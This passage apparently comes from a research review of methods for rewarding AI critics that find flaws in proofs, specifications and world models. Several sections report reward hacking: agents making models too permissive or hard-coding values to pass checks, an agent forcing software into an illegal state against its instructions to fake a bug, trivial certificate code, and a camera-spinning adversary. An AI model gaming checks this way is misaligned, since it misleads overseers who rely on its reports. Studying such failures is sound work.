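Besides theorems with hypotheses deliberately removed, Li and colleagues tested their critic on 3,000 unprovable statements that came from translating correct theorems into Lean. These flaws are closer to the mistakes an author would make in a specification. The critic refuted 174 statements (about 6 per cent) at the first attempt and 313 within nine attempts. The best existing model refuted 111 at the first attempt, so the training had helped, but the critic's first-attempt rate was far below the 49 per cent it achieved on removed hypotheses. The two rates are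 not strictly comparable because some of the translated statements may have no counterexample; Li and colleagues acknowledge that the set contains errors.

### Errors in the checkers

A language model wrote SymCE's checkers, and some take shortcuts that are not valid in general. To see how much this mattered, one of the researchers judged 177 of the checkers' decisions by hand and agreed with 97.7 per cent. Two of the 101 examples the checkers had accepted were invalid, and two of their 76 rejections were wrong. In one of the wrong rejections, the conjecture was still true and the critic had correctly answered NONE.

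Zouak and colleagues found no sign of reward hacking in this sample, but two wrong acceptances out of 101 are consistent with a true rate as high as 7 per cent. The audit also covered only a small model after about nine hours of training on one graphics card. A stronger critic trained for longer would be more likely to discover which checkers accept bad examples.

Lean is less likely to accept a wrong answer, but it checks only the statement it is given. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the statement was that some counterexample exists. The model writing the proof sometimes ignored the proposed counterexample and used another, so the model that proposed it could earn a reward for a counterexample that did not work.

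### Flaws in specifications

Three studies from 2026 apply automatic checks to specifications or formal models written by AI systems. None trains a critic, but each needs a definition of a confirmed flaw, and a future reward would depend on that definition. The studies confirm flaws by computation, by running the software, or by using human judgements recorded earlier.

*SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) looks for contradictions between a programming task's description and its tests. One AI agent turns the description into a formal specification without seeing the tests, a second formalises the tests, and a third connects the two. The system certifies a conflict if Lean confirms that no program could satisfy both. On 349 tasks whose tests the researchers had deliberately corrupted, the best detection rate was 72.8 per cent, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and the best certification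 rate was 51.1 per cent, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The system also certified 8 of 22 real conflicts from GitHub.

SpecGuard's formal method found no more conflicts than simply asking a model. With GPT-5.6 Sol, SpecGuard detected 57 per cent of conflicts and raised false alarms on 6 per cent of the uncorrupted tasks. The same model, acting as a judge with five votes, detected 60 per cent with 2.3 per cent false alarms. However, the judge classified the other 40 per cent as free of conflict, whereas SpecGuard did so for only 8 per cent and classified 35 per cent as inconclusive. Someone who treats the absence of a reported conflict as evidence that there is none would much prefer an inconclusive result to a wrong one.

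*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) uses concrete test cases to check formal specifications that AI agents wrote for 581 Codeforces problems. A specification fails if, on any test, it rejects a valid input, accepts an invalid one, rejects a correct output or accepts a wrong one. Many of the tests come from "hacks", inputs that human competitors wrote to break each other's programs. Specifications by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro passed for 77.8 per cent of the problems, and those by the two other leading models passed for 51 to 58 per cent.

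Specifications that are too permissive are easy to miss. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex passed on 58 per cent of problems when Agarwal and colleagues tested its specifications on both cases they should accept and cases they should reject. With only the cases they should accept, it would have passed on 77 per cent. When the model judged its own specifications, it approved 49 of 191 that the tests had shown to be wrong. It also wrote a correct program for 153 of 187 problems where its specification was wrong, so the errors did not come only from problems it could not solve.

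*Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to checking a world model. AI agents read the code of a distributed or concurrent system and write a formal model of its behaviour, along with invariants (properties that must always hold). A model checker then searches for a sequence of events that breaks an invariant. The sequence counts as a bug in the code only if an agent can reproduce it by running the real software. If the agent cannot, the model or the invariant may be wrong, so the agents look for evidence and repair whichever is at fault.

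Cheng and colleagues found 249 bugs, 207 of them new, in 48 systems. Developers had confirmed 68 of the 89 that the team reported. Of the violations that the agents tried to reproduce, 47.5 per cent were real bugs and 48.8 per cent came from errors in the model or its invariants. The agents had to repair the model of every system and revise the invariants for 36 of them, so a proof based on the first drafts would often not have applied to the real system.

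### How agents game a check

Cheng and colleagues check each model against recordings of the real software, and the model fails if it rules out a recorded event. Their agents often repaired such failures by making the model too permissive. They weakened the conditions under which an event could happen, or hard-coded the recorded values. For instance, a model that lets a computer vote for any candidate reproduces every recorded election, but it also allows many that the real software would forbid.

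The remedy was to check both that the model allows what the software does and that it cannot reach states the invariants forbid. One repaired model of the Kudu database matched the recordings but could erase committed entries. A search for broken invariants exposed the mistake.

An agent could still pass both checks by weakening the invariants. Specula therefore requires evidence from the code, its documentation or its history before an agent may change one. This helps prevent changes made only to pass the checks, but it relies on the existing software to determine what the software should do. About 87 per cent of the invariants cited the code or its comments as a source. If the developers misunderstood what users needed, the invariants may contain the same mistake.

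The reproduction step was open to cheating too. When Cheng and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6, a weaker model, 39 false bugs reached this step. In 33 cases the agent tried to reproduce the bug without cheating and failed. In the other six it produced the failure by putting the running software directly into an illegal state, which its instructions forbade. The stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did not do this, but nobody was training either model to produce more confirmed bugs.

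A certificate can prove nothing about the test even when there is no sign of cheating. Biyani and Dvijotham audited 60 of SpecGuard's certificates and judged 52 faithful to the task, two weak and six spurious. In one spurious certificate, the code connecting the specification to the test returned "fails" without reading the test's requirements. Lean accepted the proof because the theorem was true, but the theorem would also have been true of a correct test. If a critic earned a bounty for each certificate, writing such code would be the easiest way to collect it. A simple defence would be to run the same code on a test known to be correct and reject the certificate if the code still reports a conflict.

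Agarwal and colleagues' tests are harder to exploit because the agents see only three sample cases and the rest are hidden. A correct specification should accept all three samples, so a specification that accepted everything would pass them, but it would fail on the hidden cases.

### Beyond the checker's reach

Checks like those in SymCE, SpecGuard and Specula would leave the pump's repeated 14-minute lows unconfirmed. Verus-SpecGym could catch a flaw of this kind, but only because people had already decided which outputs were right for each problem. For the pump, a doctor would first have to label a set of glucose curves as acceptable or not, including some with repeated short lows. The critic would then learn about the dangers the doctor had thought of.

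The false alarms in SymCE would be easier to reduce. The critic was trained on the assumption that every example contained a flaw, and designers could add sound statements and reward it for answering NONE. Mathematicians can supply as many sound statements as they like because they have proofs of the original theorems, but nobody can prove that a pump's specification captures what patients need. Designers could assume that a draft is sound if doctors have approved it, but if the doctors had missed a flaw, training would penalise the critic for finding it. In meta-verification, a second model checks whether each reported flaw exists. This avoids the need for such labels but depends on the second model's judgement.

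## Experiments with rewards settled by a grader or by the author's revision

A program can test a counterexample but cannot grade a written explanation of why a proof or specification is wrong, so researchers who train critics to write such explanations need another source of reward. In some experiments, a person or another model grades the critique. In others, the author revises its work after reading the critique, and the critic's reward depends on the revision.

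### Bugs caught and bugs invented

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI used graded critiques to train CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that reviews code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT, then ranked several critiques of it. They were told to favour accurate, comprehensive and concise critiques. A reward model, a network trained to predict these rankings, then scored the critic's output during reinforcement learning.

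Critiques that made more claims caught more bugs but also invented more. Training against the reward model made CriticGPT cautious. Its precision rose well above ChatGPT's, but it could be less comprehensive on naturally occurring bugs. Part of that shortfall may be because CriticGPT had less training, since it beat a version of ChatGPT with similar training on both precision and recall.

To get longer critiques, McAleese and colleagues generated 28 candidates for each piece of code and kept the one with the highest value of

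reward model's score + m × number of passages criticised.

Here m is a small bonus for each reported bug, real or not, so an extra comment stays in the critique if it lowers the reward model's score by less than m. Raising m increased the average number of comments per critique from two to five, and the critiques reported more real bugs and more false ones. Designers can change m without retraining the critic, but McAleese and colleagues did not know which value was best. Finding out would have required training a separate coding assistant with each version of the critic, which was too expensive.

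Critics trained only on code without planted bugs were much worse at finding both planted and natural bugs. McAleese and colleagues suspect this was because contractors agreed less about which critique was better when they had no known bug to look for.

Designers can also shift the balance between precision and recall during training. In *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026), a critic judged whether answers to mathematics problems were right. One version of the reward favoured calling doubtful answers wrong, and another favoured calling them right. Compared with equal rewards, each version raised one measure and lowered the other.

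### The right score for invented reasons

The Chinese company DeepSeek found a loophole while training a critic of mathematical proofs in ordinary language. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, had the critic list a proof's problems and then score it: 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors and 0 for one with fatal errors. Mathematicians scored the same proofs. The first reward was

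reward = F × (1 − |s′ − s|),

where F is 1 if the critique has the right format and 0 otherwise, s′ is the critic's score and s is the mathematicians' score.

This reward does not depend on the list of problems. If doctors give the insulin pump's specification a 0 because it allows repeated 14-minute lows, a critic that also gives it a 0 earns the full reward, even if the problem it reports is a contradiction that isn't there.

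The remedy was a second model, the meta-verifier, which judges whether the reported problems exist and whether they justify the score. It learned this from critiques that mathematicians had graded. Its own grade, M, then became part of the critic's reward:

reward = F × (1 − |s′ − s|) × M.

Because the reward is a product of its terms, a critique with the right score but worthless reasons (M = 0) gets no reward. If designers added M instead of multiplying by it, the critique would still get some reward for its score.

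The average grade of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores stayed as accurate as before. The new reward therefore seems to have improved the critic's reasons but not its verdicts. However, the meta-verifier assigned the grades, so some of the increase may come from critiques that earn higher grades without being more accurate.

The new reward also gives the critic little reason to be thorough. One fatal error justifies a score of 0, so a critic that has found one gains nothing obvious by looking for another. This matters little for a proof that will be thrown away, but the pump's author needs to hear about every flaw.

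In the last two rounds of training, models replaced the human scorers. The critic read each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked the problems it reported. If the meta-verifier confirmed none of them, the proof got a score of 1. Shao and colleagues found that these labels agreed well with expert judgement. Still, if the critic missed a flaw in every reading, later critics would lose reward for finding it.

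The researchers also changed the author's reward, because the author tended to call its own proofs correct even when the critic could easily find flaws. The new reward gave a weight of 0.76 to the proof and 0.24 to the author's critique of it. An author with a worthless proof therefore received 0.24 for accurately explaining what was wrong and nothing for calling the proof complete. After training, the author usually identified the real problems in proofs it could not finish.

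### Matching an expert's notes

Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, made grading easier by using expert annotations. Experts marked and explained each error in about 2,000 proofs in university-level mathematics. The grading model compared each critique with the expert's notes and rewarded it for matching the verdict, the errors and the reasons. Its grades agreed with experts' grades 96.7 per cent of the time.

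Kong and colleagues also show how much a score based only on verdicts can overstate a critic's performance. Across the 11 models they tested as critics, the share of invalid proofs handled correctly fell by an average of 12 percentage points when they required reasons that matched the experts' as well as the right verdict.

They then trained a critic in several ways and tested its verdicts on 94 other proofs:

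| Training | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 76.1% | 51.6% |
| Reward for the verdict only | 65.5% | 67.3% |
| Reward for matching the expert's notes | 66.1% | 72.1% |
| Matching reward, plus more hard proofs | 56.8% | 79.8% |
| The same, plus repaired valid proofs | 81.4% | 77.0% |

The matching reward beat the verdict-only reward by 4.8 points on invalid proofs. That gap is fewer than five proofs in a test of this size, so the evidence that the matching reward is better is weak. Both rewards made the critic reject more valid proofs than before.

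The mix of training proofs had a larger effect than the choice of reward. Most of the added hard proofs were invalid, and the critic began to reject too many valid ones. Adding about 1,200 valid proofs, which models had made by repairing faulty ones, raised the acceptance rate for valid proofs from 57 to 81 per cent. The critic seems to need sound documents to learn when there is nothing to report, as with SymCE's true theorems.

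*CoVerRL* (2026) describes a more extreme failure, in which the critic ended up rejecting every solution. The critic trained alongside the author, with the majority's answer used in place of an answer key. Using equal numbers of right and wrong solutions and a different learning algorithm prevented the failure.

### Paying for the author's revision

If a critique helps the author fix a mistake, it probably pointed to something real. Designers can therefore reward a critic without grading its text. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, tried this on school mathematics problems with known answers. The author solved a problem, the critic judged the answer and commented on it, and the author revised. Only the critic was in training. Xi and colleagues compared three rewards:

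| First answer → revision | Revision is right | Change in correctness | Correction bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong → right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right → right | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Right → wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Wrong → wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

None of the three rewards taught the critic to tell right answers from wrong ones. Under the first two rewards, it became too conservative, spoiling fewer right answers but doing little to fix wrong ones. Under the correction bonus, it became too aggressive, fixing more wrong answers but continuing to spoil right ones. Each reward improved the critic's verdicts on either right or wrong answers and worsened them on the other.

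The first two rewards probably led to the same behaviour because they differ only by whether the first answer was right, which the critic cannot influence. Under either reward, a critique of a given answer earns one point more if it leads to a right revision. *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (2026), which rewards a critic for the difference its advice makes, derives the same result, that subtracting the outcome without advice leaves the average direction of training unchanged.

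An example with invented rates suggests why the correction bonus had the opposite effect. Suppose that challenging a wrong answer fixes it 30 per cent of the time, challenging a right answer spoils it 60 per cent of the time, and approving an answer leaves it unchanged. Under the first two rewards, a challenge raises the critic's expected reward only if the critic is more than 67 per cent confident that the answer is wrong. Under the correction bonus, spoiling a right answer lowers the reward by only 0.2, so the threshold falls to 29 per cent. The author got about a third of these problems wrong. A critic that couldn't tell which answers were wrong would therefore maximise its expected reward by approving everything under the first two rewards and challenging everything under the correction bonus.

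Xi and colleagues repaired this by training in two stages. In the first stage the critic earned 1 for each correct verdict on the author's first answer, and nothing depended on the revision. In the second it earned 1 for a right revision plus 0.2 for a correct verdict, with a penalty for drifting far from its first-stage behaviour. These are the results for a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on a harder set of problems called MATH:

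| Critic | Author's accuracy after revision | Critic's correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | – |
| Imitation only | 44.2% | 66.5% |
| Earlier methods that reward only the revision | 44.5–46.1% | 65.1–69.3% |
| First stage only | 45.9% | 78.7% |
| Second stage only | 47.6% | 79.7% |
| Both stages, no verdict terms in the second | 47.3% | 77.7% |
| Both stages | 48.6% | 82.8% |

Most of the improvement in verdicts came from rewarding them directly. The second stage alone, which includes a reward for verdicts, did nearly as well as the full method, so the order of training mattered less. The choice of revision reward also mattered less. When Xi and colleagues used either of the other two revision rewards in the second stage, the author's accuracy fell by less than one point on MATH, but by two to three points on another set of problems.

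Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *RefCritic*, had already combined the two ingredients in a single formula:

reward = V + λ × R.

V is 1 if the critic's verdict is right and 0 otherwise. R is the share of eight revisions that are right, and it counts only if the first answer was wrong and the critic said so. The critic therefore gets no reward for making the author reconsider a right answer. With λ = 1, the formula still slightly favours calling an answer wrong. If 30 per cent of revisions succeed, the critic maximises its expected reward by calling an answer wrong whenever it is more than 43 per cent confident that the answer is wrong.

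Tang and colleagues trained the critic for 600 steps on verdicts alone, then for 300 more with the revision reward added (λ = 1). For comparison, they also ran the last 300 steps on verdicts alone. On three sets of competition problems, the revision reward raised the author's final accuracy by a further 1.3 to 2.1 points. With a stronger starting model, adding the second phase raised accuracy by 1.2 points on one set and slightly lowered it on the other two, so the benefit may not carry over to better models.

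Tang and colleagues first tried training the critic by imitation alone. On problems from a 2025 competition, the critic's verdicts went from 52 to 81 per cent correct, but the author's accuracy after revision rose only from 14.5 to 15 per cent. They found that the critic often reached the right verdict by bad reasoning, or gave advice too vague to use.

Both experiments relied on an answer key. For tasks without one, *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) defines a reward based on an AI judge's comparison of the draft with the revision. The reward is 1 if the revision is better, 0.5 if the two are about equal and 0 if it is worse. The judge doesn't see the critique, so persuasive wording can't sway it directly, but it also can't determine whether the critique caused the improvement. For the paper's joint reward, the judge reads the draft, critique and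 revision and assesses whether the critique addressed a real weakness that the revision fixed.

### Authors that give in

A reward based on revisions also depends on how the author responds to criticism. The critic learns not to criticize if the author abandons right answers whenever it is challenged, and even an excellent critique earns no reward if the author ignores criticism.

In *ReCrit*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained the model that receives criticism. The criticism came from templates for opposing, questioning or supporting an answer without discussing its content. The reward was 1 for correcting a wrong answer, 0.6 for keeping a right one, −0.1 for staying wrong and −1 for abandoning a right answer.

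On three sets of science questions, a reward for the final answer alone had almost no net effect. The model corrected 3.9 per cent of its answers after criticism and spoiled 3.7 per cent. When the reward distinguished the four outcomes, it corrected 7.5 per cent and spoiled 3.3 per cent. With the weights above, the figures were 7.3 and 2.2 per cent. One likely reason the reward for the final answer alone did so little is that the training compared attempts with different first answers, so that reward mostly reflected which attempts had started out right.

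Raising the penalty for staying wrong from 0 to 0.1 led the model to correct more answers, but at 0.4 it corrected fewer wrong answers and abandoned more right ones.

Training an author this way might make the test of a critic fairer, because a groundless challenge would do less damage. But Xu and colleagues' templates contain no useful information, so the model could only improve by rechecking its own work. If it learned to do that regardless of the critique's content, a critic's reward would mostly measure the author's ability.

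### A model that plants the errors

Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, set two models against each other. A corruptor rewrites a correct step of a mathematical solution to make it wrong, and a detector judges whether the step is right. A program decides who succeeded by comparing the rewritten step with the original. The rewards are:

| Outcome | Corruptor | Detector |
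|---|---|---|
| Step is wrong, detector accepts it | +1 | −1 |
| Step is wrong, detector rejects it | 0 | +1 |
| Step is still right, detector accepts it | −1 | +1 |
| Step is still right, detector rejects it | −1 | −1 |

The rewards are opposed but not zero-sum, since they total 1 when the detector catches an error and 0 when it misses one. This does no harm when the two models train separately, but it would encourage collusion if a single model played both roles. *SPC* (2025) uses a similar game that is zero-sum, in which the winner gets 1 and the loser −1.

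Half of the detector's training examples were original, correct steps, which discouraged false alarms. The rest came from current and earlier versions of the corruptor, so that the detector would still catch old errors.

The corruptor's errors became subtler as training went on. In one problem, a die has the faces 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8, and the first roll changes its numbers. Early in training, the corruptor miscounted the odd faces. Later it misread the rule for changing the numbers. By the end it correctly calculated the chance of a 2 after an odd first roll and after an even one, but it gave the two chances equal weight, although an even first roll is twice as likely.

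Juneja and colleagues used the detector to guide other models through mathematics problems, and report accuracy 3.4 points higher than with the best earlier detector. A plain average of the scores they list gives a smaller gain, about 2.3 points. Using a larger model as the corruptor helped more than using a larger one as the detector, which fits the idea that a critic learns from the variety of errors in its training.

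The detector kept missing one type of error, the use of a theorem without checking its conditions. For example, it accepted solutions that applied a test for alternating series to a series whose signs do not alternate. Juneja and colleagues suspect that the corruptor rarely produced such errors. A critic of the pump's model could have the same weakness. If the model planting flaws mostly changes numbers and signs, the critic gets little practice at noticing that a clause holds only while the patient is resting.

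The corruptor is also an unusual author, because its only task is to produce flaws. *RLAC* (2025) pits the critic against an author whose task is to write well. The critic names one requirement that the text probably violates, an outside validator decides whether it does, and both models learn from the decision. *Generative Adversarial Reasoner* (2025) rewards the author for sound steps that lead to right answers and the critic for correctly detecting errors.

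### The missing comparison

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared opposed and shared rewards for author and critic while keeping the task, models and training data fixed. The detectors that Juneja and colleagues used for comparison learned from different errors, so the gain over them may come from better examples rather than the opposed reward. Xi and colleagues rewarded their critic for the author's success but did not train the author, so their experiment could not test the main argument for a shared reward, that it gives an author less reason to hide its doubts.

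Researchers could compare the two rewards directly by training the author and critic twice from the same starting point, using problems with an answer key and some planted flaws. In one run, the author would lose whatever the critic gained from each verified flaw. In the other, both would receive the score of the revised answer. The researchers could then compare how many flaws the critic found, how many it invented and how often the author pointed out its own mistakes.

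## Experiments that reward an adversary for a world model's prediction errors

Designers can compare a world model's predictions with what actually happens and use the size of the error as a critic's reward, without a grader or an answer key. The critic in these experiments is an agent that acts in an environment rather than writing reports, and it gets more reward when the model predicts the results of its actions badly.

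### Artificial curiosity and the noisy TV

Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced this idea in 1990 as artificial curiosity. *Generative Adversarial Networks are Special Cases of Artificial Curiosity (1990)* (Schmidhuber, 2019) describes the original design. One neural network, the world model, learns to predict the effects of actions, and a second network, the controller, chooses the actions. The world model is trained to reduce its prediction errors, and the controller is rewarded for those same errors, so their objectives are zero-sum. Once the model can predict a situation, the controller gets no reward there and moves to others.

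This works well when the environment is predictable. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents in 54 environments, mostly Atari games, with prediction error as their only reward. In 70 to 75 per cent of the Atari games, the agents scored higher than an agent acting at random. They learned to avoid dying, because death returned them to the start of the game, which the model could already predict.

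The scheme fails when part of the environment stays unpredictable however much the model learns. Researchers call this the noisy TV problem, after the standard example of a television showing white noise. The model's prediction error in front of the screen never falls, so the agent can stay there and collect the reward forever. One attempted fix counted only errors about things the agent could affect. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) recounts that this fix failed when the agent had a remote control, because it could then affect the television.

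The noisy TV problem can also arise with the insulin pump. Suppose glucose readings jump about at random when a patient lies on the sensor during sleep, so that any model is wrong by 8 mg/dL on average. The current model is wrong by 6 mg/dL after exercise, but retraining could reduce that to 1. A critic rewarded for raw error will study sleeping patients instead of patients who have just exercised.

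### Paying for learnable error

Schmidhuber's remedy, from 1991, was to pay for the model's improvement:

reward = error before training on an observation − error after.

The critic should then earn nothing for noise, because training doesn't make noise easier to predict. In a 1997 version, two learners bet on the outcomes of experiments and the loser's stake went to the winner, much like the bets against the pump's model. A related approach rewards the critic for error above the level that would remain after training. In the pump example, the critic would earn 8 − 8 = 0 for the sleeping patients and 6 − 1 = 5 for the exercising ones.

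Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, compared these rewards in a simple grid of 900 cells. Each cell in one half always displays the same pattern of 200 black or white pixels, while each cell in the other half displays a new random pattern on every visit. The agent moves around while the world model learns to predict the patterns. After 35,000 steps, these were the model's average errors on the predictable half:

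| What the agent earns | Error |
|---|---|
| Nothing (it moves at random) | 2.35 |
| Raw error | 7.11 |
| Improvement after one training step | 2.94 |
| Error above an estimated noise floor | 1.86 |
| Error above the true noise floor | 1.74 |

A model that predicted mid-gray for every pixel would score 7.07, so the raw-error agent's model learned essentially nothing about the predictable half. The agent moved into the random half within a few thousand steps and stayed there.

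Rewarding one-step improvement avoided the worst of this but still did worse than moving at random. Bhaskara and Wang say this is because an estimate based on one observation is unreliable. Another likely reason is that training on a random pattern reduces the error on that same pattern, so noise still produces a small reward. Their own method trains a second network to estimate how much error will remain for each cell. That is easier than predicting the pattern, and the network's estimate for the random cells was within 5 per cent of the true value after 400 steps.

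An agent designed to avoid noise can explore less when there is none. In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) also reward improvement, using a network that predicts the previous model's error. In a task where a car has to climb out of a valley, their agent reached 76 per cent of the possible states without noise and 67 per cent with it. An agent rewarded wherever several models disagreed reached 91 per cent without noise and 61 per cent with it. Each method had only five runs, so the difference under noise could be due to chance.

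A more serious problem for a safety critic is that the reward counts a missing variable as noise, although a missing variable is one of the most important flaws a critic could report. Bhaskara and Wang point out that their noise floor includes any error the model cannot learn to remove, which they consider an advantage because it saves effort. If the pump's model has no input for exercise, retraining may never reduce its error after a run. In that case, the estimated floor rises to 6, and the critic's reward for studying exercise falls to zero. Designers could reduce this risk by estimating the floor with a richer model than the one under criticism.

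### PROWL's adversary in Minecraft

*PROWL* (Güzel, Seidenschwarz and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to a modern video model. This world model has 1.3 billion parameters and predicts the next frames of the game Minecraft from the preceding frames and the player's actions. It first learned from recordings of people looking for caves. Such recordings contain few of the rare combinations of actions on which the model is likely to fail, so Güzel and colleagues trained an adversary to find them.

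The adversary starts as a copy of VPT, a model that learned to play Minecraft from online videos. It plays an episode in the real game, the world model predicts the same episode, and a program compares the two. The score for an episode has three parts:

score = z(F) + λ × z(M) + ΔF.

F is the frame error, the difference between predicted and real frames in the compressed form the model uses. M is the motion error, the difference between predicted and real pixel movement from one frame to the next. The function z converts each error to the number of standard deviations above or below the average of the stored episodes, and λ is the weight on the motion error. ΔF is the change in an episode's frame error since the previous round of retraining.

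The motion term catches a failure that the frame error can miss. A model that freezes the picture when the player turns quickly may still produce plausible scenery. In one clip with heavy movement, two versions of the model had nearly equal frame errors, but one had motion errors over 60 pixels, while the other's were 20 to 30 pixels.

ΔF works in the opposite direction from Schmidhuber's remedy. When the model improves on an episode, ΔF is negative and the episode loses priority, so retraining concentrates on failures the model hasn't yet fixed. An episode of pure noise would keep its priority because the model never improves on it, so the score doesn't protect against a noisy TV. It is also unclear whether the adversary's reward is the whole score. In the paper's main text it is, but in the appendix the reward is frame error alone, and the full score is used only to select episodes for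 retraining.

The protection comes from a penalty for straying from a frozen copy of VPT, the reference policy. The adversary maximises

reward − c × D,

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far its choice of actions differs from the reference policy's, and c is the strength of the penalty. After every 24 episodes, the world model trains on an even mixture of stored episodes and the original human recordings.

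### Results on new tasks

More training might have improved the model without any adversary. Güzel and colleagues therefore ran a matched-compute baseline with the same loop, the same mixture and the same number of updates, but with the frozen reference policy playing the episodes. They tested the models on 300 clips of people doing three other tasks: making a waterfall, building a village house and building an animal pen. PROWL's results here are for c = 1.0 and λ = 0.10, and lower errors are better:

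| World model | Frame error, all clips | Motion error, all clips | Frame error, hardest 10% | Motion error, hardest 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human recordings only | 0.651 | 28.2 | 0.989 | 37.1 |
| Matched-compute baseline | 0.645 | 25.6 | 0.917 | 31.6 |
| PROWL | 0.629 | 24.6 | 0.903 | 29.4 |

PROWL's frame error was 2.5 per cent lower than the baseline's, and its motion error was 3.9 per cent lower. On the hardest tenth of the clips, the gap in motion error grew to 6.9 per cent, while the gap in frame error shrank to 1.6 per cent. The adversary helped, but the comparison with the baseline shows that ordinary play accounted for about 70 per cent of the total reduction in motion error.

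Güzel and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so some of these small differences may be due to chance.

### Weak and strong penalties

With a penalty of 0.5, the adversary learned to spin the camera. It turned the view about twice as fast late in training as the adversaries under stronger penalties. The world model's errors stayed high, but training on the spinning episodes caused visual glitches instead of improving the simulation of the game. Güzel and colleagues call this reward hacking. The effect of spinning can in principle be learned, unlike white noise, but learning it used up capacity needed for other parts of the game. A fast turn also brings unseen landscape into view, which the model can't predict reliably, so part of the error was probably irreducible.

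Güzel and colleagues classified episodes by combinations of actions, such as turning quickly while sprinting forward and sidestepping. Across all their adversaries, they counted 27 combinations that appeared in neither the human recordings nor the baseline's episodes. Adversaries with a penalty of 1.0 produced the most of these, and the camera-spinner produced none. On these combinations, PROWL's motion error was 9.1 per cent lower than the baseline's.

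A penalty of 1.5 produced fewer new combinations but gave good results on hard cases closer to ordinary play. The model trained this way had 5.8 per cent lower frame error than the baseline on failures that other adversaries had found. It also did better than the baseline in predictions lasting 10.8 seconds. On one of the two measures of picture quality, the baseline had barely improved on the original model in these predictions.

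These results do not show which penalty is better, because Güzel and colleagues tested each of the two successful configurations mainly on the tasks they expected it to suit. The configurations also differed in the weight on motion, 0.10 for the first and 0.25 for the second.

The penalty removes useless errors by discouraging unusual behaviour, so it also discourages some useful discoveries. Suppose there are only two actions, c is 1.0 and the adversary chooses one of them half the time. By the paper's main formula, the penalty is 0.51 if the reference policy chooses that action 10 per cent of the time, and 2.76 if it chooses it 0.1 per cent of the time. If the reference policy never chooses the action, the penalty is infinite.

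For the pump, the reference might be the recorded behaviour of ordinary patients. A strong penalty for departing from it would stop the critic from exploring impossible meals, but also realistic cases such as a patient who drinks, skips dinner and goes for a run. Designers could instead forbid only what is physically impossible and leave rare behaviour unpenalised, but they would need another defence against noise.

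### A missing wall

Rare behaviour matters because a system that relies on a flawed model may end up in the situations the model gets wrong. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) demonstrates this with world models that language models write as code. In the simplest example, a cart can move left to a small reward or right to a large one, but a wall blocks the way right. The written description omits the wall. A language model writes a program that predicts the cart's motion. The program passes a test if it reproduces 40 sampled runs in which the cart moves at random.

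If a random run hits the wall with probability r, the chance that N independent runs all miss it is

(1 − r)^N.

With the wall in one position, r is 0.0114, so there is a 63 per cent chance that all 40 runs miss the wall. The program then passes the test even though it leaves the wall out. A planner that uses a program like this drives the cart to the right in every episode, hits the wall and stays there, because the program keeps predicting that the next push will succeed. The planner earns 0.02 on average, compared with 17.77 for a planner with the correct model and 0.53 for random movement.

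Aguilar Martín tried this with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and its smaller version. In all 20 sets of runs without a collision, the resulting program passed the test and failed in use. Stricter tolerances don't help, because the program is exactly right everywhere except at the wall. A second, independent set of 40 runs helps somewhat, reducing the chance that both sets miss the wall to 40 per cent.

The size or frequency of an error is also a poor guide to its harm. When Aguilar Martín doubled the drag on the cart in the model, every random run exposed the error, but the planner performed no worse with that model. A critic rewarded for each wrong prediction would earn far more from the drag error than from the wall error.

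Finding a counterexample does not guarantee a repair, either. When the sampled runs included a collision with the wall, both models wrote the correct rule in all 20 cases. When the obstacle was a sticky circular patch on a plane, the samples included contact with at least one patch in 76 cases, but no program described the circle correctly. About half used a straight boundary instead. The test rejected all 76 programs, so the counterexamples prevented false approvals. But a critic rewarded only when the author successfully revised the program would have received no reward for them.

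The planner that fell into the trap would have worked well as a critic. It hit the wall in every episode, so one trial in the real environment would have exposed the flaw that 40 random runs usually miss. This suggests rewarding a critic for errors along the routes a planner would choose, since those are the errors that affect the planner's decisions.

### Exploring where the model is uncertain

In *OPINE-World*, Courtis, Li and Sanner (2026) use a planner in this way. Their system plays the games of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that gives an AI system no explanation of the rules or the goal. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 writes a Python model of each game, and a planner searches the model for a sequence of actions that should win a reward. If the plan fails in the game, the mismatch with the model's prediction is a counterexample, and Claude revises the code. Courtis and colleagues call this goal-directed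 falsification.

A planner can't test what its model leaves out of every promising plan. If the model does not include the effect of a button, for example, no plan will press it. The system therefore also counts what happens when it applies each action to each type of object in a given context. It gives each combination the priority

1 − (count of the most common result) / (1 + number of trials).

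An untried combination has priority 1. After nine trials with the same result, the priority is 0.1, but after nine trials that split five to four, it is 0.5. ARC-AGI-3 games are deterministic, so mixed results mean the model has overlooked a relevant difference. In a noisy environment, mixed results could be due to chance. A coin toss would keep a priority of about 0.5 however often the system repeated it, so the noisy TV problem would return.

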